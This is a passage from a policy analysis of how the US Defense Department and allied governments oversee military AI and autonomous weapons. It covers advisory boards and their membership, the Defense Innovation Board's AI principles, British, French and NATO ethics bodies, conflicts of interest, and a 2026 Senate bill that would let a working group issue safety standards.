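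The definition of a major AI system may also exclude some weapons. To qualify, a system must be used by at least 500 people in the department each year, and it must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Basumallik and colleagues warned that some of the most powerful AI might have few users. A loitering munition that the Army had issued to a few units could fall below the threshold, and a prototype still on the test range would not count. The team's framework might still apply to the model inside such a munition, but the secretary would not have to assess it by 2028.

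### Staff, meetings and substitutes

Basumallik and colleagues worried that the Steering Committee could become a box-checking exercise. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required only one meeting every three months. Its members already have full workloads and might pass the job to subordinates.

The lack of staff is probably the most serious of these faults. Section 1533 provides no staff or money either, though the head of the assessment team already runs an office that could do some of the work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act directs legislators to give a new committee adequate staff, quarters and funds, but this does not help a body made up only of officials. Even authorised posts can stay empty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had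 filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that if the secretary set up the Steering Committee on the last permitted day, it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. The small number of meetings is less worrying by itself, because the Science, Technology and Innovation Board also plans only about four a year. But the Board has paid staff and subcommittees that can work between meetings, while the Steering Committee would have to borrow people from other offices.

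Section 1533 sets no minimum number of meetings, but it sets deadlines for finished work, which Congress can check more easily than attendance. The Steering Committee has to produce only the report, and nothing more is due in its remaining 11 months. The assessment team's deadlines may be too far apart. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the team's framework is due a year and a half after the law, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. They also noted that Congress had set no performance thresholds and had left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

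Delegation matters more for the Steering Committee than for the working group or the assessment team. Offices send representatives to the latter two by design, because both need people with time to read test reports. The Steering Committee is supposed to formulate policy, and a subordinate may lack the authority to settle a dispute between, say, the Army and the chief digital officer. Section 1535 sets no quorum and does not restrict substitutes. Basumallik and colleagues thought lower-ranking staff might draft a report that met Congress's requirements but put off the difficult disagreements.

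They were encouraged, however, that similar committees had helped spur the department to act on software and autonomous systems, and that Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for this one. His March letter, in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), focused on competition with China.

It is not publicly known whether either body exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the department had set up the Steering Committee or held a first meeting. The law does not require the department to announce either. The department also does not appear to have announced the assessment team by early December, although it may have briefed Congress privately.

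### How secretaries have emptied and merged boards

A defence secretary who wants different advice can replace a board's members without changing its charter. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin, the new defence secretary, suspended the department's advisory committees and dismissed nearly all members appointed by defence officials. Members appointed by the president or Congress generally stayed. The offices that sponsored the committees then had to justify keeping each one.

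The next administration did much the same. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff paused the boards for a 45-day review and asked sponsors to explain in one page how each board's advice had been useful and fitted the president's goals. On April 23, Hegseth ended the members' service and gave sponsors two days to notify them (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). The deputy secretary could keep individuals whom a board needed for national security reasons. The order again spared boards whose members the president or Congress appoints (Maher, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, 2025).

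Austin's order also removed members of boards that Congress had created, such as the Reserve Forces Policy Board. A secretary can therefore replace most of a board's members even when a statute preserves the board itself. The Act's rule against inappropriate influence by the appointing official did not prevent either purge, and anyone who accepts a seat now has reason to expect that a new secretary may remove them.

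In January 2026, Hegseth approved merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into a new board. He did not need Congress's permission because both were discretionary. Both had lost their members in 2021. The science board was about 70 years old and the innovation board about ten, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) described the merger as ending an era of "indecisive overlapping groups".

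Some of the overlap had been deliberate. Under the Department of Defense's *Amended Charter* (2016), the innovation board had up to 20 members, many of whom had run large companies, and the chair of the science board joined them without a vote. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board describes itself as combining the science board's technical expertise with the innovation board's private-sector practices. After a second round of appointments, the new board had 33 members, and the Department of War said the board would replace "competing recommendations" with unified advice. A single board should give senior officials less to read, but if two boards disagree about how much testing a new kind of weapon needs, the secretary at least learns that experts dispute the answer.

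Congress may soon make the merged board harder to abolish. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence law, would write the board into permanent law with up to 50 members, an executive director, support staff, a public charter and quarterly meetings. A December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists a section with the same title as the Senate's. If Congress enacts the section, a future secretary would need a new law to close the board, but could probably still replace its members.

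## Who sits on these bodies

An autonomous weapon raises problems in at least seven fields: weapon safety, machine learning, testing, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), the law of war, military operations and ethics. Few people are expert in more than two, so a board's knowledge changes when a defence secretary replaces its members, and the choice of members largely determines which faults a review can find.

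### What each specialist can find

In the earlier example of the Army's loitering munition, the new recognition model adds supply trucks to the target list. A weapon-safety engineer would ask what happens if the munition finds no truck within its hour of flight, because it then has to come down somewhere with a live warhead. Most of the other specialists study attacks, so they could easily overlook a flight that ends without one.

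A machine-learning engineer would want to see the pictures used to train the model. If the developers photographed military trucks on a desert range and used pictures of civilian trucks in city traffic, the model may have learned to recognise sand rather than military trucks. It would still score almost perfectly on test pictures from the same two places, and a lawyer or a general who read the score would have no reason to doubt it.

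Testers might expose that fault in the field, because they choose conditions that the developers did not. They would park civilian trucks beside military ones, hang nets over both, and ask an opposing team to fool the munition. But they score each attack against a list of correct targets, and the list can be wrong. The law of war protects a military truck that is carrying only wounded soldiers and displays a red cross. If testers check only whether the munition found a military truck, they would record an attack on this one as a success. A lawyer would notice the error, which the model could not avoid by recognising military trucks more accurately.

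An officer with recent combat experience might know that an allied army drives the same truck, or that units short of ammunition will send the munition down a highway regardless of the manual. A human-factors specialist would watch tired crews use the launch screen, and might see them accept whatever search area appears or fail to find the control that removes trucks from the target list.

The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's main scientific board, advised designers in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) to let people, or other machines, determine whether a fielded system is "operating reliably and within its envelope of competence". The Army's crew cannot do that after launch because the munition has no data link. They can last use their judgment at the launch screen, so the screen's design matters more than it would for a drone that sends back video.

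The case for an ethicist is harder to make, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm. But an army may not want to make every attack the law allows. Civilians may be driving the supply trucks, some of them under threat. An ethicist would ask whether the Army is willing to kill those drivers before anyone has looked at them, and who would be responsible for a mistake. The Army might decide that it is willing, but it would at least have to give its reasons.

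Lawyers fill two of the ten seats in the American working group, which also includes testers, AI specialists and military planners. The directive reserves no seat for human factors or ethics, though an office could send somebody with that background.

### How the Defense Innovation Board wrote its AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board's work on AI ethics provides the fullest public record of an advisory body consulting most of these fields. In July 2018 the Department of Defense asked the board, which then advised it on technology and management, to propose principles for combat and non-combat AI. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* described all 16 board members as technologists. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) noted that the chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chairman of Google and at the time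 a technical adviser to its parent company.

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months consulting other people on its *AI Principles* because technologists could not cover the subject by themselves. An appendix to the supporting document describes the process. Staff first looked for experts in computer science, design, ethics, law, sociology, robotics, political science, arms control and military operations, and deliberately included people whose support for the Department of Defense varied. The staff then held closed discussions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019.

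The participants included Yann LeCun of Facebook; Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI; a member of the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare, who later criticised the 2023 directive, also took part. So did Colin Kahl, who became under secretary for policy in 2021, which gave him one of the three votes in the senior review.

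The board planned a public session alongside each discussion. It had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the Federal Register's office, so the board could not announce the session. It held the other two and posted the transcripts. It also received almost 200 pages of written comments.

The board had a separate channel for officials. Representatives of about 25 organisations, including the military services, their lawyers and several research institutes, met monthly with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians examined the draft principles for problems they might cause in operations. The board also held a classified session in which participants used current intelligence about military AI to look for ways the principles could fail.

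The list of fields that staff set out to cover does not include weapon safety or testing. The board heard from some people who knew about testing, including a researcher from the Institute for Defense Analyses, but it did not seek out testers as it did lawyers and ethicists. This may be partly why its advice on testing was mostly about work still to be done.

### Five principles and twelve recommendations

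The board approved its report at a public meeting on October 31, 2019. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the department should aim for AI that is:

- responsible, meaning that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for the AI's development, deployment, use and outcomes;
- equitable, meaning that the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people;
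- traceable, meaning that technical experts understand how the AI works and can audit its data, design and methods;
- reliable, meaning that each system has a defined domain of use, and that testers check its safety, security and robustness there throughout its life;
- governable, meaning that the system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves.

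Board members argued about the last of these until the end. An earlier draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, without saying who or what would do it. One member, Danny Hillis, felt strongly that the word "human" should appear, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). The final text called for "human or automated" deactivation. A colleague explained that the automated part need not be AI and could be simple software with fixed rules, or hardware that made certain actions physically impossible.

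Four of the twelve recommendations concerned institutions. The board wanted the department to issue the principles formally, create a senior steering committee for AI, have its Joint AI Center check that programmes followed the principles, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. Four more were to invest in AI engineering, research on deterrence and escalation, making AI results reproducible, and a university programme on safety. Another was about training staff.

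The remaining three recommendations are the most useful for reviewing weapons. The board asked for reliability benchmarks that include comparisons with human performance, better methods of testing AI, and a classification of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk. Under that classification, the department would adopt mature technology quickly for low-risk jobs and examine the rest more carefully. Together, the three form the beginnings of a safety standard, though the board left others to set the numbers.

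Breaking Defense reported that the board did not address when, if ever, an algorithm might decide to take a human life. Board members said they were as interested in maintenance and personnel software as in weapons. The principles can therefore help a reviewer ask good questions about the Army's munition, but they don't identify any weapon the department should refuse.

### What the department adopted

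The defence secretary adopted all five principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the official list "just about identical" to the board's. It was close, but some of the changes weakened the text. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI, but the department's version makes its personnel responsible only for development, deployment and use. It promises to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had said "avoid". The department also cut the phrase "human or automated" from the fifth principle, including the word Hillis had fought for, which had been in the text for less than four months.

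The recommendations had more mixed results. The memorandum carried out the first, and according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*, the Joint AI Center became the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The 2023 directive then made the principles part of both rounds of the senior review, which is probably the board's most concrete effect on autonomous weapons. But the department still lacked a common way to grade AI uses by risk in December 2025, when Congress ordered the assessment team to match the level of scrutiny to the risk of each use.

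The principles' current standing is uncertain. In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that leaves them out. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy has a section on replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It also requires officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, which would make it harder for a supplier to insist on limits stricter than the law.

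Omitting the principles from a strategy does not repeal them, however. Under a Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, which cites an executive order from January 2025, staff must still follow the 2020 memorandum. The directive's references to the principles also remain in force until officials revise it. A former senior defence official told Defense One that policy statements were "window dressing" as long as testing standards stayed high, because poor software would then never reach the troops. That argument is fair for the principles on bias or reliability, which a good trial can check, but less convincing for the first principle, because no trial determines who is responsible for a mistake.

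### Five bodies compared

The Defense Innovation Board's consultation was unusually broad. The table compares the board with four other bodies that have advised on military autonomy or AI.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Access to secrets | What it published | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Innovation Board | 16 technologists | The department | Held a classified session on the principles | Report, supporting study, transcripts and comments | Merged into a new board |
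| US Defense Science Board | Outside scientific and technical experts | The department | Received briefings on military programmes; generally met in private | Unclassified report on autonomy | Merged into the same board |
| British AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Officials, academics, company staff and a campaigner | The Ministry of Defence | Unclear | Minutes, terms of reference and members' names, since 2024 | Reportedly replaced |
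| French defence ethics committee | 18 civilians and military people | The defence minister | Unclear | Opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons | Apparently still in place |
| NATO Data and AI Review Board | National representatives | Member governments | Unclear | Little about its deliberations | Apparently still in place |

The Defense Science Board's study was more technical. The under secretary then in charge of acquisition asked for it in 2014, and the study group finished gathering information in August 2015. The group heard briefings on weapons already in service, military research and commercial products. Paul Nielsen, one of its two chairs, ran a software institute at Carnegie Mellon and later took part in the Defense Innovation Board's consultation.

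The study found "substantial operational benefits and potential perils" in autonomy, and concluded that the department had to adopt it faster. It described trust as the main obstacle. It called for designers to make systems trustworthy from the start, and for new methods of testing and simulation because the existing ones did not suit software that learns. It also proposed ten demonstration projects, but described department-wide changes to engineering, testing and training as far more urgent than any single programme.

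The department asked the science board where autonomy could be useful, and the innovation board which principles should govern AI. The science board's engineers called for speed, while the innovation board's more varied members called for ethics. Since each board was answering a different question, it is impossible to tell from the two reports how much their membership affected their advice.

### The British panel and its critics

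Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. The panel included both officials and outsiders, and the ministry's second most senior civil servant chaired it. The centre's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the panel as a source of "constructive challenge" with no decision-making power. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) lists two lieutenant generals and the head of security policy among the official members. A legal adviser attended in support.

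The outsiders held very different views. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) shows that the December 2025 meeting included a senior engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, two professors who work on ethics, the head of an analytics firm, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ministry's chief scientific adviser also attended. The American working group has no comparable seat for a campaigner.

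The panel worked in secret at first. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), officials told members at the first meeting that the ministry would disclose the panel's existence later. By 2023 its existence was public, but its papers were not. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, obtained documents through a freedom-of-information request and published them in *Military AI* (2023). The documents showed that the independent members had repeatedly asked for more openness.

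One member gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons that spring. She said a meeting lasted an hour and a half and "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, and that the panel had so far only commented on drafts it received (Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023)).

The ministry had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the Lords committee wrote in its December 2023 report that it had "not found this yet to be the case". The committee asked the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with a yearly report. It also wanted the panel to examine how ethical principles worked in armed conflict, and to cover autonomous weapons.

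The ministry accepted part of this. In the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it promised to publish the panel's minutes, terms and membership, and said it was considering regular reports. It also defended the panel's record, saying the panel had been "instrumental" in developing the ministry's AI principles and had reviewed real cases, including three research projects. It replied that the panel's terms already covered autonomous weapons, but rejected the Lords' request for an official definition of an autonomous weapon.

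Officials published the minutes and continued to publish new ones, as the panel had wanted. At its January 2024 meeting, members called the Lords' attention to transparency helpful, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). However, the panel met less often than planned. In 2021 officials had expected it to settle into a quarterly cycle, which would have meant about 20 meetings by the end of 2025, but the December 2025 meeting was the eleventh.

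The panel may no longer exist. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, written after June 2026, reports that the Ministry of Defence has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. A ministry web page still describes the ethics panel in the present tense, but this is weak evidence that the panel survives, because the page names the second permanent secretary as chair, although the chief scientific adviser had taken over by December 2025. If Drone Wars UK is right, the body's name no longer includes "ethics", and it is unclear whether the ethicists and the campaigner sit on the new group.

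### France draws a line, and NATO works on a certificate

The French defence ministry created its ethics committee in 2020 as a permanent body of civilians and military people. In April 2021 the committee published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons that advised the government to renounce fully autonomous ones. The Defense Innovation Board had avoided ruling out any kind of weapon. The committee gave legal, ethical and military reasons for its advice, among them that fully autonomous lethal weapons would break the chain of command.

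The line is less restrictive than it sounds because the committee defined "fully autonomous" narrowly, as a weapon that could change its own operating rules and attack outside the limits commanders had set, without any human assessment of the situation. The committee accepted partially autonomous weapons, to which commanders could delegate identifying and even engaging targets within fixed limits of time, space and mission. The Army's munition, which has a ten-kilometre search area and a one-hour limit, is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it might fall into the category the French committee accepted under safeguards.

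The committee's influence is hard to measure because the defence minister had already said in 2019, two years before the opinion, that France would not entrust decisions over life and death to a fully autonomous machine. The opinion added a definition and a set of conditions to that policy.

NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022. Its members represent their governments, so it is closer to a committee of officials than to the French body or the British panel. Its main task is writing a certification standard to help governments and companies check whether AI meets NATO's principles for responsible use. NATO had planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but in February 2024 the UK Government said that the board was still developing it, and no final version appears to be public. Thirty-two governments have to accept the text, which may explain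 some of the delay.

### Outsiders' business interests

People who understand the newest AI often work for or invest in companies that sell it. When the Defense Innovation Board wrote its principles, its chair was advising Google's parent company and another member was a Google vice president. The board also recommended that the department move to large-scale cloud computing, which Google sells. That may well have been good advice, but it shows that a board can benefit an industry without mentioning a product.

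The Department of War usually addresses conflicts of interest through ethics rules. Its *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) covers the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which replaced the two older boards. Members from outside government serve as "special government employees", so they are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. They must use their own judgment and may not represent an employer or a cause. A campaigner or a company executive could therefore join only as an individual expert.

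The rules leave some gaps. Candidates complete their financial disclosures only after the secretary or deputy secretary has approved them, when rejecting them would be awkward. The search for candidates begins with suggestions from the board's staff and senior officials, and the plan includes no open call. It lists science, technology, innovation, manufacturing and acquisition as fields members should know. It does not list law or ethics, though officials may add other subjects of special interest.

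Investors present a similar problem. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026) reported that the defence secretary appointed Marc Andreessen in June 2026 to the board, which advises on strategy. Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in Anduril, which makes the Altius drone. The board's view of how much the military should rely on drones could affect what such companies are worth, even though the board does not choose the drones.

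Research on drug approval gives some idea of how much these ties matter. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and members disclose their links to drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members over 15 years. Members with a financial tie only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who sat on the maker's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

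Biased votes do not necessarily change a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida, Stine and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings and found only a weak link between conflicts and votes. Removing the members with conflicts would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

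These findings apply only loosely to defence boards, which seldom vote on a single product, but they would apply much better to a body that examined individual weapons. For such a body, the drug research suggests that officials should worry most about a member whose only tie is to the weapon's manufacturer, and less about an engineer who has worked for many companies in the industry. There seems to be no similar study of defence advisers, partly because defence boards rarely publish votes.

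### Clearances and independence

An adviser without a security clearance cannot read classified test results or learn how an enemy might fool a weapon. In 2024 the British Ministry of Defence was still considering how far independent experts could examine sensitive cases. Until an ethics panel can examine such cases, it can comment only on policies and on examples that officials choose.

Some of the outsiders can be given security clearances, or officials can remove secret details from a case, such as a sensor's exact range, and keep the parts that raise the question. The Defense Innovation Board did much of its work in public and then tested the draft in a classified session. That order suits general principles, because a draft can be public even when the intelligence used to challenge it is secret. It would suit a real weapon less well, because the secret details may determine whether the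 weapon is safe.

Clearances also affect who gets chosen, because people who already hold them or can get them quickly have often worked for the military. The Department of War named 33 members of the new American board in May 2026 and listed eight of them with a retired military rank. The list also includes Christopher Miller, a former acting defence secretary, and David Norquist, a former deputy secretary. Such members know how the department works and where its programmes tend to fail. But they are outsiders only in that they no longer work there, and some of them helped build the system they now advise on.

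Meetings can also be closed to the public. When the department announced the new board, it didn't say whether the board would meet in public, as the innovation board had, or in private, as the science board had. The board's three-day meeting in May 2026 was closed, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*. The board's first assignments were a missile test range in the Pacific and the department's delivery of software, so there may have been good reason to close the meeting. None of the assignments announced so far is about autonomous weapons.

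Officials avoid most of these difficulties. They already have clearances, they can ask a programme office for its test data, and they know which assurances tend to be worthless. But they review their own department. An officer on the working group may need a good performance report from a superior who wants the weapon, and a civilian may have to work with the same programme office next year.

Defenders of such a group can reply that a defence department contains competing interests. The director of operational test and evaluation must by law report to Congress as well as to the secretary, and the lawyers on the working group do not answer to the service that wants the weapon. These divisions give some members a reason to object, but the group publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

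Outsiders also face pressure. Members of the new American board need their appointments renewed every year, and two secretaries since 2021 have dismissed whole boards. But an independent member of the British panel was able to complain about it to Parliament, and the ministry then published the minutes. An official on the working group with the same complaint would normally have to take it to a superior.

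A department could combine the two by having officials examine each weapon and asking a few security-cleared outsiders to check a sample of the finished reviews. The outsiders would see real evidence without delaying every purchase, and officials would know that someone with no career in the department might read their reasoning. Members with a financial tie to a weapon's manufacturer or its rivals could recuse themselves from that weapon's review. The department would probably have to give the outsiders a public charter, even if all their meetings were closed.

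## The 2026 proposal to let the group issue safety standards

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill that would put the working group into law and let it issue safety standards, a power it has never had. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require the defence secretary to charter an Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which would also advise on individual weapons, as the present group does. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which may help explain why the committee put a revised version into its own draft of the fiscal 2027 defence law the same month.

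The senators took much of the bill's text from the 2023 directive, in places word for word. If Congress enacted the bill, the department could no longer drop the group or the reviews by issuing a new directive. But the bill would not repeal the 2023 directive, so a weapon might have to pass both the existing senior review and the new one until the department reconciled them.

### From weapons to AI in general

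The directive applies to weapons, but the bill would also cover any "artificial intelligence capability" the department uses, a term it does not define. Extending the review beyond weapons makes sense for software that sorts drone footage and recommends targets, because it can lead soldiers to kill the wrong people and the directive's review does not cover it. But the department also uses AI for routine office work, and the bill as written would put that software through a review designed for weapons. Officials would have to verify, for example, that a system completes its "engagements" within the area its commander intended, a requirement that has no clear meaning for a program that drafts memos.

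The bill would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Its five duties closely track the Defense Innovation Board's five principles. The board's principle on bias becomes a duty to ensure accuracy. The principle on shutting down a misbehaving system becomes stricter, because the bill requires "a means for human intervention" and would no longer accept automatic deactivation alone.

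Officials would also have to assign each system to one of two levels, which the bill calls levels of human judgment but defines by risk. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The Army's loitering munition from the earlier example would be at Level 2, as would almost any other weapon with a warhead. Other AI is at Level 2 if it uses data that privacy law protects, or if its failure would severely affect its own mission. A payroll program could therefore be at the same level as targeting software, and the definition for other AI does not mention danger to life.

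The levels would have little effect. Level 2 AI would need a privacy assessment, but every weapon would face the same review and tests whatever its level.

The odd definition causes more trouble in the bill's list of prohibited uses. One item bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which would turn the department's main policy test into law. The bill's only definition is the pair of risk levels, which can't show how much judgment a commander must exercise. The other bans, which are clearer, cover AI that decides to launch a nuclear weapon, and the surveillance of people in the United States without a warrant or other legal authority.

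### One official instead of three

The bill would take both approvals away from the directive's three officials and give them to the under secretary for research and engineering alone. Before fielding, the under secretary would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who would lose the power to refuse approval. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition would have no formal role in either decision.

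Engineers are better placed than policy staff to judge much of the evidence, and an official who decides alone can't shift the blame for a mistake to two colleagues. But the research under secretary also oversees much of the department's work on new technology, and could be judging a weapon that the same office had funded. The directive at least involves a different under secretary before fielding. Whether a commander keeps enough judgment over an attack is also only partly an engineering question.

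The review would also start earlier, before a decision to begin prototyping. Commanders sometimes take prototypes to war, so it makes sense to check them. The under secretary would have to verify six things, including that the design accounts for risks to bystanders, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. A small company with a new idea for a drone would still lack much of that evidence.

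Before fielding, the under secretary would have to verify four things:

- demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment;
- protections against failure, tampering and cyberattack are in place;
- lawyers have updated their review;
- staff will monitor changes in the system's environment, data and use.

The directive also requires results from realistic trials at this stage, but the bill's list omits them. A separate part of the bill assigns testing to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office the department cut sharply in 2025. The director would have twelve duties, most of them similar to requirements in the directive. Testers would have to check software with the best methods "available to the Department", so the checks could be weak if those methods are poor. No clause expressly requires the under secretary to wait for the director's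 results.

### Approvals that expire

Approval under the directive has no expiry date. Under the bill, each verification would last three years, after which a weapon already in service would go through the review again "as if it had not been deployed". Repeating the review suits learned software, because the vehicles and landscapes it encounters can change even when the code does not. It would also create a steady workload. The bill does not specify what a unit at war should do with a weapon whose verification has lapsed.

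A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. Unlike the directive's rule on modified weapons, the bill does not list features to compare. If the Army added supply trucks to its munition's target list, it could argue that the new version was similar because the airframe, warhead and search limits had not changed. That argument would almost certainly fail under the directive. The bill is stricter than the directive about the passage of time but looser about modifications, even though a modification is probably more likely than the passage of time to make an approved weapon dangerous. Each variant would still have to resemble a weapon that officials actually reviewed, so the Army could not stretch the rule indefinitely.

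The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review for a system the department was deploying in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The bill calls the waiver temporary but allows it "for longer than one year", so as written it has no upper limit. The phrase looks like a mistake for "no longer than". Commanders would still have to obey the law of war, but they might use a weapon whose final version no lawyer had examined.

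### Ten exceptions and a committee's objection

The bill exempts ten categories, many of which match the directive's exclusions, including mines, unguided munitions and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. It exempts supervised weapons that stop fast or massed attacks whatever they are defending, whereas the directive requires that people be on the base or on board. The bill is stricter than the directive on cyber weapons, exempting only those "reasonably judged to be non-lethal". It also exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, which might keep payroll software out of the review but might equally exempt targeting software, the best reason for widening the coverage.

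The last exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. Elsewhere, the bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and to keep a means of shutting them down. The Army's crew could do neither after launching a munition with no data link. To use the exception, the secretary would have to find, after a full review, that the munition was safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous supervision. This comparison is sensible but hard to make where jamming rules out the supervised alternative. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and the exception would apply only if none of them objected within 30 days.

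Congress probably cannot give a committee that power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation. The Court reasoned that Congress makes law when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, and that it can do so only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Under the bill, an objection from a single committee would change what the secretary may lawfully field, without a vote in either chamber.

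Defenders could reply that Congress would only be attaching a condition to an exemption it did not have to grant. Justice Byron White made a related argument in his dissent in *Chadha*, but the majority rejected it. Courts are much more likely to uphold laws that require an agency to notify Congress and then wait, so the notice and the 30-day delay would probably survive.

If a court struck out only the objection, the secretary could use the exception once the 30 days had passed. If it struck out the whole exception, the department might have no lawful way to field a weapon that nobody can monitor. The bill has no clause stating which result Congress would prefer. A secretary might respect an objection anyway, because the same committees control the department's budget.

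### Nineteen words on standards

A single clause would give the group the power to "develop and issue safety standards" tied to the "use of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities in evaluation of such capabilities". The senators may have meant standards that officials would apply when evaluating a weapon, such as a limit on how often the Army's munition may mistake a civilian truck for a military one. Grammatically, the clause better fits rules for using AI to evaluate other AI, for instance when a program generates test scenes or scores the results. Such rules would be useful but would not determine how safe a weapon has to be.

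Even on the broader reading, the group's standards might not bind anyone. Neither the under secretary's two checklists nor the director's testing duties mention them, so a weapon could fall short of the standards and still pass the review.

The bill names no members, chair, deadline or budget for the group. It requires a charter but leaves its contents to the secretary. The secretary could leave out the testers and lawyers who sit on the present group and appoint only staff of the under secretary whom the new group advises. The secretary could instead appoint outside engineers, but the group would then probably have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

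Parts of the clause seem to be left over from the directive. Services could ask the group whether a weapon needs "senior-level approval", a term not used elsewhere in the bill's process. The group would support the vice chairman before formal development, although the vice chairman has no role at that stage. Its support before deployment would cover weapons but not other AI, even though both need verification.

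The research under secretary, the testing director and the assessment team that Congress ordered in 2025 already work on standards, and the bill does not determine whose standards would take precedence if they conflicted.

### Giving advice and setting standards

There is a practical case for giving both jobs to one group. Its members would see many of the weapons under review and learn which test plans tend to be inadequate and which faults recur. A separate standards committee would have to get that knowledge second-hand, and much of it would be classified. The department may also struggle to find enough people who understand both machine learning and weapons testing to fill two bodies. Even a rough standard, if written by people who had reviewed the weapons, could make decisions on different weapons more consistent.

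Issuing standards would be difficult because the group would also be helping services prepare for the review. Its members might spend months improving the Army's test plan and then have to decide how often a recognition model may err. They would know what error rate the Army's munition could achieve, and a stricter limit would suggest that their earlier advice had been too generous. A service might also press for a standard that its own weapon already met. Or the group might never issue the standards, because helping with a weapon that has a fielding date will usually seem more urgent than writing a document with no deadline.

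Other American agencies have combined similar jobs, with mixed results. The Federal Aviation Administration writes safety standards for aircraft and certifies that aircraft meet them. This system has mostly worked, despite serious failures such as the Boeing 737 MAX. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought those jobs conflicted.

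The proposed group falls between the two. It would not promote weapons itself, but it would advise an under secretary whose office develops new military technology, under a law that calls for as much autonomy as practicable. Congress could easily reduce the conflict by letting the group draft the standards and having the director of operational test and evaluation issue them, since the director also reports to Congress.

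### What the Senate committee changed

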